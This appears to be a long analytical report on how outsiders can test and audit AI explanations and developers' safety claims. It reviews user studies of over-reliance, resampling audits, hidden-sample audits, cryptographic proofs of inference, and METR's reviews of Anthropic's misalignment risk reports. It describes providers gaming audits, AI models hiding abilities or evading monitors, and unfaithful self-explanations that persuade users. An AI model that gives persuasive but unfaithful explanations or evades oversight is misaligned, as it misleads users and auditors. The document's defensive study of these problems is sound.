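In a rating test, people say what they think of an explanation. In a task test, they try to solve a problem with a known answer, and researchers measure whether the explanation helps. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, ran both tests on the same 189 people.

Participants had to choose the age at which fictional Americans should claim their state pension to get the most money over their lifetimes. They practised on ten cases and saw the best answer after each one. A third got no explanation. Another third got an empty one, such as a statement that claiming at 70 brings this person the most money in the long run. The rest got an actual reason, for example that the person will live long and should therefore wait for higher monthly payments.

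Everyone then did ten more cases without help. The average error was 2.52 years for people who had received real reasons, 3.05 for those with empty explanations and 2.87 for those with none. Real reasons clearly worked better than empty ones. Their advantage over no explanation was less certain, because it was statistically significant for the bonus money people earned but not for the size of their errors.

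Yet people were equally satisfied with the agent whether its explanations were real or empty. Their satisfaction with the practice session depended more on how well they did than on which explanations they had read. *Trust Me on This* reports a related result from a controlled study (2026) of AI answers based on retrieved documents, in which people's trust did not always match the objective quality of the answer.

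A standard meant to resist persuasion can't rely on ratings, because a provider can raise its ratings by making its explanations longer, warmer or more confident without making them more accurate. In a task test, persuasion lowers the score whenever it leads people to a wrong answer.

That works only if the test has enough cases in which the convincing answer is wrong. Suppose an explanation is so persuasive that people accept everything the AI system tells them. If the system is right in 90 of 100 test cases, they score 90%, which looks excellent, but if it is right in only 50, they score 50%, no better than tossing a coin. Because the score depends so much on which cases are in the test, the provider should not choose them.

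It also helps to count over-reliance and under-reliance separately. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. If one rises sharply while the other falls, a single accuracy figure may show little change.

Even a good task test may not measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg's misleading highlights, for example, would pass such a test. Asking people to predict the model's decisions on changed inputs comes closer to measuring it, because the right answers depend on what the model does.

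### Catching the wrong answers

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked 125 high school graduates to judge a language model's answers to hard entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

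The study split participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. The other four also saw, respectively, the model's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, a separately generated argument for the answer, and arguments both for and against it. The "difference" column below is right answers accepted minus wrong answers accepted, so a higher number means people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

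| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Difference | Explanations rated helpful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 6.2 | |
| Argument for | 74.0 | 58.0 | 16.0 | 83.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 20.8 | 72.4 |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 | 15.0 | 64.0 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0 | 54.0 | 21.0 | 56.5 |

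People found the one-sided argument the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although another model had written it afterwards. People who saw it also accepted the most wrong answers. The full reasoning got the lowest rating but was among the best at helping people tell right answers from wrong ones.

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures are less clear-cut. Every kind of explanation widened the gap between how people judged right and wrong answers. In the group that saw no explanation, 47.3% of the accepted answers were wrong, the highest share of any group. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of seven percentage points between two groups could easily be chance. Showing both sides is promising but needs a larger trial.

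*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) began with a study of 16 people who used ChatGPT to answer factual questions and could ask it for sources. They initially accepted its answer in 9 of the 13 cases where it was wrong, with an average confidence of 6.15 out of 7. Across that study they avoided its mistakes 11 times, seven of them after checking a source. These numbers are very small, but Palod and colleagues report that a larger experiment afterwards had similar results. In it, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, whereas sources reduced reliance on wrong ones.

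*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier work suggesting that explanations can stop people from blindly accepting bad advice, but only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it.

### Predicting what the model will do

Hardly any papers on explainable AI test explanations on people, and even fewer ask people to predict a model's behavior. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, did so with 28 volunteers. Each volunteer saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and guessed how GPT-4 would answer a related question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

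With explanations, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct guesses in 700, which could be due to chance. On the scale that Mayne and colleagues used, this gain is about 5% of the possible improvement, less than half the lowest score they found with language models as observers.

Some explanations led people to abandon a correct first guess. In one case, GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs. A participant inferred that GPT-4 would also judge police officers to be in danger, and guessed wrong.

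Hong and Roth also gave the task to language models. On average, explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15. These averages cover explanations from three models, while the volunteers saw only GPT-4's, so the two sets of results are only roughly comparable. On the cases that people had also judged, the language model's guess matched the person's only about 60% of the time, which is poor for a yes-or-no question.

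Researchers use language models as readers because, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) notes, studies with people are hard to scale. It warns that these simulated readers can bypass the explanation. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) found that written explanations of energy forecasts raised the confidence of language-model judges without improving their accuracy on any of five tasks. Because the judges were language models, this is not a finding about people.

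A regulator could afford some human testing. Palod and colleagues' 125 participants could earn at most $5 each, or $625 in total.

### An explanation nobody can use

Some researchers would object that worrying about persuasion misses the point of explaining. Martens and colleagues define a good explanation as one that fits the recipient's mental model, meaning their working picture of how something behaves. The fit depends on who is asking and why. In one of their examples, a rejected loan applicant receives a list of the 100 most important inputs, when $200 more income would have been enough for approval. Even if the list is faithful, it fails the applicant. The Court of Justice similarly held that a complex formula alone is not an explanation.

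This is a strong argument against certifying explanations by a faithfulness score alone, but it doesn't justify relying on ratings. An explanation that nobody can use already fails a task test, because people do no better with it than without it. Martens and colleagues also describe a danger of fit. A doctor may follow flawed advice because the explanation agrees with what the doctor already believes, even though the model works differently.

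Choosing the task is the harder problem. If participants only had to say what Alice should change before she applies again, her lender's letter would pass the test even though it leaves out gender.

A test can also measure whether an explanation makes people's decisions fairer. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports this benefit in an experiment on parole decisions. The researchers simulated both the recommendations and the explanations to control the direction and size of the bias, so the experiment did not involve anyone with a reason to hide it.

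### From paid volunteers to auditors

None of these studies tested working auditors or regulators. The closest evidence comes from *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which compared tutors with members of the public on tutoring decisions. The public over-relied on wrong AI suggestions more than the tutors did when the AI gave only a label or when it highlighted parts of the text. When the AI gave its reasons in words alone, the two groups did not differ significantly. Expertise may therefore protect people less when an explanation is written in fluent prose, though a non-significant difference doesn't show that the groups were equally vulnerable.

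Shymanski and colleagues cite evidence that experts' ratings are more informative than those of lay people, and limit their conclusions to people without expertise in the task. An auditor may also be more suspicious than a volunteer earning a few dollars, and may have days to work instead of minutes. But an auditor who reads a hundred well-written explanations from the same company may get used to trusting them. Laboratory sessions of 20 minutes can't show which effect is stronger.

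Whether the auditor can check an explanation probably matters more. Most participants in these experiments could only read and decide, like a regulator who receives only a company's documents. The results give that regulator reason for caution, and the non-binding annex on persuasion in ISO/IEC's draft offers little protection. Schneider and colleagues recommend laws that guarantee auditors access to the model, because auditors who can run it can compare an explanation with what the model does.

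## How outsiders can check an explanation or a developer's account

Suppose a regulator can run the model that the lender used to refuse Alice. The easiest way to use that access is to repeat the lender's own work. The lender hands over its explanation specification, and the regulator picks some past refusals, runs the specified method on them and compares the results with the letters the lender sent.

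### Re-running a random sample

The auditor can re-run the explanations without the model's weights, because LIME, SHAP and many counterfactual programs work from inputs and outputs alone. A small random sample can be enough. If the lender replaced 2% of its explanations with more convenient ones, the chance that 150 randomly chosen cases include none of them is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%. Re-running those 150 explanations therefore gives the auditor about a 95% chance of finding at least one replacement, whether the lender sent 10,000 letters or a million.

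Rarer substitutions are harder to find. Say the lender refused 10,000 people and replaced only the 50 letters that would have mentioned gender. That is 0.5% of the total, so 150 re-runs have a 53% chance of finding one, and the auditor would need about 600 for a 95% chance. An auditor who suspects what the lender is hiding can improve the odds by re-running the cases most likely to be affected. If all 50 letters went to the 1,000 refused women who came closest to approval, 150 re-runs within that group would almost certainly find one.

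All of this assumes that the auditor draws the cases from a complete list. If the lender supplies the sample or drops awkward letters from the list, the percentages are meaningless. One safeguard is for the lender to log every letter as it goes out and deposit a digital fingerprint of the log with the regulator. The fingerprint is a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the log later.

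The method for generating explanations also has to be fixed and repeatable. DiCE gives the same counterfactual twice only if the lender kept the random seed. A language model may give different reasons on a second run. Engineers can remove most of that randomness, but the provider must do this before writing to the customer. The auditor must also test the model that made the decisions, and because lenders retrain their models, they would have to keep the old versions.

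If all 150 letters match, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of the letters departed from the stated recipe. The recipe may still be bad. For example, Alice's lender could state openly that it compares women only with other women, and every letter would match. A mismatch doesn't prove dishonesty either, since a software update can change the numbers.

### Questions that the provider can't recognise

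A provider that knows which cases an auditor is checking can behave well on just those cases. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite a Reuters investigation of Meta's public advertisement library. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators were searching for, ran the same searches and deleted the scam adverts it found. The regulators then found fewer scam adverts, and Meta avoided the cost of checking its advertisers.

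Their August 2026 paper deals with fairness audits. The auditor sends the provider a list of people, compares the approval rates of two groups, and fails the provider if the gap exceeds a tolerance. A provider can cheat on this test by changing very few answers. With 200 men and 200 women on the list, each altered answer moves one group's rate by half a percentage point, so changing two of the 400 answers hides one percentage point of the gap. In general, the provider has to change (gap − tolerance) × (size of the smaller group) answers to pass.

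The proposed remedy is to hide the auditor's sample inside a much longer list. The auditor and the provider agree on the long list, then the provider answers every item and commits to its answers with a code that would expose any later change. The auditor collects only the answers in its sample, using a technique called private information retrieval, which keeps the provider from learning which answers the auditor took.

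In a small example, the provider's answers for four people are 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the auditor wants the third. The auditor sends the list 0, 0, 1, 0 with every entry encrypted, so that all four look like noise. The provider multiplies each entry by the matching answer and adds up the results, which this type of encryption allows without decryption. The total is an encrypted 1, which only the auditor can read. With a one-gibibyte table of answers, a query takes about 0.12 seconds.

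The provider now has to look fair on a sample it can't see. Godinot and colleagues prove that it can pass with probability 1 − δ by changing

(gap − tolerance + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n)) × N

answers, where n is the size of the smaller group in the hidden sample and N its size in the long list. The square root is a safety margin against an unlucky draw.

The auditor secretly includes some "canaries", people for whom it already knows the provider's true answer, perhaps because it applied in their name as an ordinary customer. If the provider changes its answer for even one canary, the auditor can detect the manipulation, so the more answers the provider changes, the more likely it is to be caught. The table gives the results for three of the paper's seven comparisons. In each, the auditor uses 50 canaries and a long list twice the size of the sample, and the provider tries to hide half of its gap.

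| Data and groups compared | Answers to change, ordinary audit | Answers to change, hidden sample | Chance of detection, ordinary audit | Chance of detection, hidden sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (predictions of reoffending), race | 39 | 156 | 67.9% | 90.0% |
| Credit card customers, gender | 38 | 152 | 20.2% | 36.4% |
| HateDay (posts on Twitter), language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The true improvement is probably smaller, because the formula gives a number of changes that is enough to pass but not necessarily the smallest such number. In all seven comparisons, the safety margin is larger than the tolerance, so the published figures assume that a cautious provider removes its entire gap. A provider willing to risk failing could change fewer answers. For race in COMPAS, the usual formula for sampling error suggests that removing about 60% of the gap would give an 80% chance of passing,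 and the auditor would then detect the manipulation about 75% of the time. If the provider accepted a 50% chance of passing, it could remove only half of the gap, and the auditor would detect the manipulation no more often than in an ordinary audit. Detection depends on the share of answers the provider alters, which a longer list doesn't raise by itself.

Hiding the sample still prevents the easiest way to cheat, which is to patch only the cases under test. The method works badly when one group is small, as the HateDay row shows, and it gives little assurance if the long list doesn't resemble the provider's real customers. Godinot and colleagues call the method a proof of concept.

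They tested the approach on decisions, not explanations, but expect it to work for any measure where one can calculate how much altering a single answer changes the result. The share of refusal letters that mention gender is one such measure. Canaries would be easy to find because every refused applicant already has a letter. If the long list consisted of past applicants, the lender couldn't know which of them had shown their letters to the auditor, so each explanation it altered for the audit might contradict one of those letters.

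### A proof with every letter

Both of these checks need an auditor, but cryptography could let Alice check something herself. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) starts from Bordt and colleagues' conclusion that post-hoc explanations fail when the parties' interests conflict. One reason is that a lender with a secret model can make decisions with one model and explain them with another.

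*ExpProof* closes that gap in two stages. The lender first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. Each decision then comes with an explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the recipient check that the lender did a stated calculation correctly on secret data without seeing the data. If Alice's proof passes, the lender used the committed model for both her decision and her explanation, and followed the stated method with the committed settings.

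*ExpProof* uses LIME, which in the main tests fitted a weighted sum to the model's answers for 300 slightly altered copies of the applicant's data and reported the five inputs with the largest weights. A lender could cheat by trying many random seeds for the copies and keeping the explanation it liked. To prevent this, the lender commits to one random number beforehand, the applicant sends another with the application, and the system uses their sum, so neither side can steer the result. This deals with the seed problem that defeated the auditor in Hinns and colleagues' experiments, at least for LIME.

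Cryptographic proofs are slow, so Yadav and colleagues avoid proving every step. The lender fits the weighted sum in the normal way, and the proof only confirms that the fit is close enough to the best possible one. On three standard datasets of census and credit records, a typical proof took 1.17 minutes to produce and 0.11 seconds to check, and was about 10 kilobytes long. At that speed, one 64-processor server like theirs would need about eight days to produce proofs for 10,000 letters.

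BorderLIME, a variant meant for applicants far from the threshold, took 4.85 minutes. All 300 copies of such an applicant might be refused, leaving LIME with no differing decisions to compare. BorderLIME therefore first looks for the nearest profile with the opposite decision and explains the model's behaviour there.

These models were neural networks with two layers of 16 units or forests of five or six decision trees. They were fairly close in size to a retail credit scorecard but far smaller than a language model.

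The limits of the proof matter more to Alice than its cost. Yadav and colleagues state that their system can't stop a lender from training a biased model to produce harmless-looking explanations, as Slack and colleagues demonstrated with LIME in 2020. They regard a verified calculation as only one of three requirements, alongside faithfulness and resistance to such attacks. The lender also chooses the settings. It can't change them from one applicant to the next, but it could have picked flattering ones before committing to them. Everyone also has to see the same commitment, because a lender that gave each applicant a different one could still switch models.

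### Proofs for large models

Applicants can't re-run a large language model at home to check it, as Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. Cryptographic proofs were also impractical until recently. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* reported that the best zero-knowledge methods were thousands of times slower than running the model normally.

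By November, that figure had fallen a long way. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that lets a company commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times the normal cost. Proving every response would still be very expensive, but a regulator could ask for proofs of 150 random responses, which would cost about as much as producing 10,500 to 14,250 ordinary ones.

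A proof like this establishes where a self-explanation came from, but not whether it is true. When Claude said it carried the 1 to add 36 and 59, that explanation would have earned a valid proof because Claude did output it, whether or not it added the numbers that way. The proof is more useful combined with prediction tests, since it would assure the auditor that the model answering the edited prompts is the one customers get.

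### What weights and documents add

Tools for reading a large model's internals have been unreliable in tests, so the more dependable advantage of having the weights is that the auditor can run the model on its own computers. The provider then can't see the questions, slow the auditor down or swap the model halfway through, so the auditor doesn't need private information retrieval. The auditor can also search for disguises like the one behind Xin and colleagues' flat plot. It still has to confirm that it received the right file, for instance by having the provider prove that some live decisions came from those weights.

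To learn how the lender chose its explanations, the auditor still needs documents, such as records of the settings the team tried and dropped or emails about which counterfactual to send.

Outsiders can also use a developer's documents to find choices that look like technical facts. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives an example from OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task in a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. Martino Lena finds this defensible because it errs towards overstating a dangerous ability, but the safety report does not identify it as a choice. She wants the AI Office to list the points where developers make such judgements, so that developers have to disclose them.

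### What METR could and couldn't confirm

The fullest recent examples of deep outside access concern a developer's account of its own safety, and explanations of model behaviour are only a small part of that account. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. The argument has eight claims, on matters such as whether models could hide abilities, how much harm their known faults might do, and whether monitoring would catch them.

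METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed that argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call the review relatively lightweight in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its own conclusions.

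METR's best guess was that the risk had been low as of July, but it attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. METR could therefore support the report's conclusion while rejecting much of the argument for it. Someone who reads only a company's summary can't judge the conclusion and the argument separately.

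Private examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to judge the company's monitoring weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even so, Jurkovic and colleagues were assessing a document that Anthropic had written. They could find weak arguments and missing evidence in it, but they couldn't confirm from reading alone that Anthropic had run its experiments as described.

METR had been more critical of an earlier Anthropic report, the February 2026 edition. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk.

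### More access, and more redactions

Anthropic changed the terms in mid-October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promised a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic reasoned that much of the relevant evidence can't be made public because it could help attackers or competitors. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that six METR staff had moved into the company's offices and that Anthropic could no longer veto what they published. Anthropic could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

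Three weeks later, METR published two documents based on this kind of access, both about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still disclose that there were redactions and describe, in a table, the important evidence it could not discuss.

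METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where the central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private numbers that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

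The public wording and the letter to Alice about a raise and two more years of work were both accurate. Re-running a calculation wouldn't have exposed a problem with either, because the problem was the choice of which true statements to make. Finding this kind of problem requires someone who has seen the alternatives and is free to describe them.

### Who counts as independent

The EU's AI Office has begun to define who may serve as an outside evaluator of the riskiest general-purpose models. In July 2026, it presented draft requirements to experts from 19 organisations. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the aim is to create a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. Evaluators should know the field in which the risk arises, have the skills to test models for it, and be free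 from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The experts raised questions about how to score financial and managerial independence, and the AI Office may still change its position.

Under Anthropic's criteria, its evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges argues that many METR staff would probably have to step aside under the rules for accountants, and also objects that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has.

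SE Gyges wrote this in September, before the new access began. METR's later reviews are critical enough that the charge of friendliness looks overstated. The point about authority still holds, because METR works inside Anthropic by invitation and Anthropic decides what must be redacted. The AI Office doesn't need an invitation because it has the legal power to demand documents and evaluate models.

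Martino Lena objects that additional experts still measure developers against standards the developers set. A scoring system for evaluators doesn't change that. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, said that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes.

### Secret tests, payment and publication

Repeatable tests of explanation methods also need someone to hold the secret test models. This would best be a public body, such as the AI Office or a national testing institute, that sells neither explanation tools nor audits. Companies would send in their method, and the body would run it and return only a score. If it sent the models out instead, they would no longer be secret after one use. Each score would still reveal a little about the models, so the body would have to replace them regularly.

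Paying for audits is awkward because the natural payer is the company being audited. Banning auditors from owning shares in the company doesn't help much if they hope it will hire them again next year. The simplest arrangement is probably for companies to pay a fee to the regulator, which chooses the auditor and alone can dismiss it.

What an auditor has to publish depends on the check:

| Check | What a second auditor needs to repeat it | What anyone could see |
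|---|---|---|
| Re-running a sample | The log of letters, the saved model, the software version and the seeds | How the auditor drew the cases, how many it drew, how many failed to match, and the fingerprints of the sealed files |
| Audit with a hidden sample | The long list, the provider's committed answers and the canaries | The tolerance, the size of each group, and how many canaries the auditor used and how many failed |
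| Cryptographic proof | The commitment, the settings, the proof and the program that checks it | All of it except the applicant's own data |
| Review of a safety account | The same private documents and access to staff | The conclusions, a list of the withheld evidence, and which conclusions depend on it |

METR already does much of what the last row requires. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read the unredacted report and described what Anthropic had cut from the public version. Readers still have to trust METR, but they know what they are trusting it to have checked.

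Most of the confidential information behind explanations of individual decisions is personal data, which an auditor can replace with invented data. A lender could publish 100 invented applications, with the decision and explanation for each, and let anyone submit them to the live system to check whether the results match.

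## Competing proposals for a regime that outsiders can check

An auditor with access to a lender's records or model still needs a standard to judge the lender against. Researchers have made at least six proposals and disagree about whether outsiders should judge the explanation, the procedure that produced it, or the model's decisions.

### A common score for audits and contracts

Seth and Sankarapu argue that any explanation is acceptable today because auditors have no agreed measure to judge it by. They want core benchmarks, extra metrics for each field, and expert judgement. A buyer could write scores on these benchmarks and metrics into a contract, which would help a small lender that has to explain decisions made by software it bought and can't inspect.

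The most detailed version comes from Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, who proposes an "Explainability Debt Score". This is the share of a system's decisions for which no available explanation reaches a set quality. The quality of an explanation is

0.5 × coverage + 0.3 × agreement + 0.2 × stability

Coverage is how much of the variation in the prediction SHAP attributes to the eight most important inputs. Agreement is how similarly SHAP and LIME rank the inputs, and stability is how little the explanations of similar decisions change from week to week. The pass mark in Pathak's case study was 0.75.

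The case study followed a fraud detector that screened 50,000 transactions a day for a financial company. Its accuracy stayed at 98.46% all year while its debt score rose from 0.11 to 0.23. If this result is right, a company that monitors only accuracy could miss that its model's explanations are steadily getting worse.

But Pathak's figures are inconsistent. Pathak reports that the score had breached its limit by the day of an audit, although the score was 0.23 and the limit was 0.25. Pathak also presents the breach as predictable six months ahead, but at the stated growth of 0.008 a week, a score of 0.17 in week 26 would reach the limit in week 36, not in week 50 as forecast. Transactions above $10,000, which made up 12% of the volume, supposedly contributed 0.18 of the 0.23, but they couldn't contribute more than 0.12 even if every one of them failed. (The weekly samples included a larger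 share of these transactions, but their reported failure rate of 62% would then have pushed the total above 0.23.) Pathak also writes that Article 13 of the AI Act has applied since August 2026, which overlooks its postponement.

The more serious objection is that a provider could improve its score without improving its explanations. Pathak leaves this as a question for future research, but the formula already suggests that it can. Only the best available explanation counts, so adding another method to the list can raise a provider's score but never lower it. Alice's lender would also score well. Its model has three inputs, so the top eight cover all of them, and its explanations would be stable if it always compared women with women. That would give it 0.70 even if SHAP and LIME agreed on nothing, and slight agreement would take it past 0.75, so the explanation that gives gender no weight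 could pass.

Seth and Sankarapu propose developing metrics that nobody can shift by adjusting the settings, and continually testing them against deliberate attacks. No existing metric clearly meets that standard. In *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) expect legal thresholds to turn oversight into "box-ticking". They found that one well-funded company advertised "in-depth explainability" for its image product, while its technical documentation showed that the software used LIME.

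A weak score can still help reject the worst methods. Even Bordt and colleagues, who are much more hostile to post-hoc explanations, accept that tests can exclude a method whose output doesn't depend on the model. But they deny that a test can show which of two reasonable explanations is more correct.

### A recipe fixed in advance

Because their attempts to detect cherry-picking failed, Hinns and colleagues recommend prioritising reproducibility, standardisation and limits on the procedure over detection. The explanation specification should include a rule for breaking ties. If ties are frequent, the ranking criterion is probably too coarse.

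Goethals and colleagues would give the provider less discretion. They want governments to agree on which explanation method to use in which situation, after hearing from the people affected, and to make independent audits compulsory. Since this will take time, they propose that regulators demand full disclosure of methods and settings in the meantime.

A fixed recipe is attractive because nobody has to settle which explanation is best. The lender only has to apply the same rule to everyone. In one of Goethals and colleagues' scenarios, a lender tells applicants it likes to borrow slightly less, and tells the others to double their income or change their age. The lending model could be perfectly fair, but only the first group gets advice it can use. A fixed recipe stops the lender from choosing advice person by person, although an auditor would still have to check whether the recipe itself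 serves one group worse.

A lender could rig the recipe before declaring it, and every later rerun would still match. DiCE, the counterfactual program in Hinns and colleagues' experiments, lets its user list the inputs that an explanation may change. If the lender leaves gender off the list, its letters will never mention gender. It could plausibly defend the omission, since advice to change gender would be useless to Alice. Before seeing Alice's application, the lender could also try 50 recipes on last year's refusals and declare the one that makes it look best.

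Goethals and colleagues concede that disclosure leaves room for manipulation. A natural response is for the regulator to prescribe the explanation method, including the comparison group and the list of inputs. This seems workable for credit scoring, where lenders use similar data for similar decisions. It would be harder for new uses of AI, and Goethals and colleagues doubt that one method will be best everywhere. A regulator that chose badly would impose the same blind spot on every lender.

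### No post-hoc explanations between opponents

Bordt and colleagues think that a better recipe would miss the point. Their argument has five premises:

1. A lender and an applicant who may contest a refusal have opposed interests. The lender gains from an explanation that nobody can challenge.
2. A complicated model's decision generally has no unique true reason.
3. The lender can therefore choose among many defensible explanations, and has an incentive to choose one that suits it.
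4. An examiner who wants to know whether an explanation relates to the model at all must be able to query the model.
5. An examiner who can query the model can test it for discrimination directly and doesn't need the explanation.

They conclude that post-hoc explanations are trivial or harmful when the parties are opponents, and that examining the system is a better way to achieve the law's goals. If society is unwilling to give the lender any discretion, it should forbid opaque models for that use.

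The evidence for the third premise is strong. On a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one type of model also worked for another, even though both had refused the applicant. On a diabetes dataset, two models made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for a patient who received the same prediction from both. The lender can therefore influence its explanations by choosing between equally good models, and an examiner would have trouble calling either choice improper.

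Bordt and colleagues trained two classifiers on breast cancer data. One was trained properly and reached 96% accuracy, while the other was trained on random labels and reached 36%. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart, so someone who saw only the explanations might not notice that one model had learned nothing useful.

The fifth premise is the weakest. An examiner may not need the explanation, but without it Alice may never learn that she has grounds to ask for an examination. An explanation also commits the lender to claims that an examiner can test. If the lender writes that gender played no part, but changing the gender reverses the decision, the examiner has found a false statement as well as a biased model. The lender has no excuse for that statement, even though the decision has no unique true reason.

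In 2022, Bordt and colleagues described the right to an explanation as unsettled. The Court of Justice has since confirmed that right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, so European regulators can't simply drop explanations.

Bordt and colleagues could reply that a letter may do harm by convincing Alice that her refusal was justified, and that a right to have someone test the model would serve her better. That is a good argument for adding such a right, but not obviously for abolishing the letter. They call for more research on what an examiner can establish by querying a model, and acknowledge that examining a system built by a large team would take considerable staff and money.

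### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explaining opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practice. She wants developers to build models that people can understand instead, such as a short list of rules or a scorecard that adds up points. Such a model is its own explanation, so nobody has to check whether a second program described it correctly.

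*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says it is unclear whether high-stakes decisions ever need a black box. It criticises most people who use machine learning for never trying to build a readable model. It notes that the field developed for low-stakes tasks such as recognising handwriting and placing advertisements, whereas in a high-stakes decision one mistake can be too many.

Opponents usually answer that readable models predict less well. Goethals and colleagues, for instance, attribute the use of opaque models to their better performance on complex data. Bordt and colleagues' experiments offer a rough idea of the cost, although they were designed for another purpose:

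| Data | Readable model | Opaque model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 74% (logistic regression) | 76% (boosted trees) | 2 points |
| Diabetes | 71% (linear regression) | 74% (random forest) | 3 points |

A difference of two points would mean 200 more wrong predictions per 10,000 applicants, which a lender would notice. But these are small public datasets, and chance could explain gaps of this size. The readable models were also standard ones, built without the serious effort that *The Secrets of Machine Learning* recommends. The results are consistent with the Canadian report that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, which questions whether opaque models always perform better. They don't show that readable models are just as accurate, and they don't apply to language models, which have no readable substitute for most of what they do.

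A stronger objection is that readability helps only the people who get to read the model. Alice's lender already has a readable model, and anyone with the formula could see that it gives 20 points for being a man. But the lender sent her advice about a raise instead of the formula. Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested them between parties with opposing interests. Goethals and colleagues listed this as an open question a year later. A developer can also hide a bias in a readable model by giving points for something that men have more often than women.

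Rudin's supporters could reply that these problems are much easier to handle in a readable model. An auditor who obtains the formula Alice's lender uses can find the 20 points in a minute, without an explanation method. For that to work, the rule must require the model to be disclosed to the auditor as well as readable.

### Testing decisions on real groups

Huang and Hooker leave the choice of model to the company and focus on how the model affects actual customers. They advise companies to examine real outputs by age band, location or any other relevant characteristic, and to treat explanations "as signals, not proof". They base this warning on partial dependence plots that looked neutral even though the model's predictions had hardly changed. They also want companies to employ people who can challenge a clean-looking plot. In their view, a board that approves a model because its plots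 look good hasn't necessarily approved the decisions the model will make.

This has an advantage over every explanation test because the auditor measures what harms people. It also works for opaque models. The difficulty is deciding what a gap between groups means.

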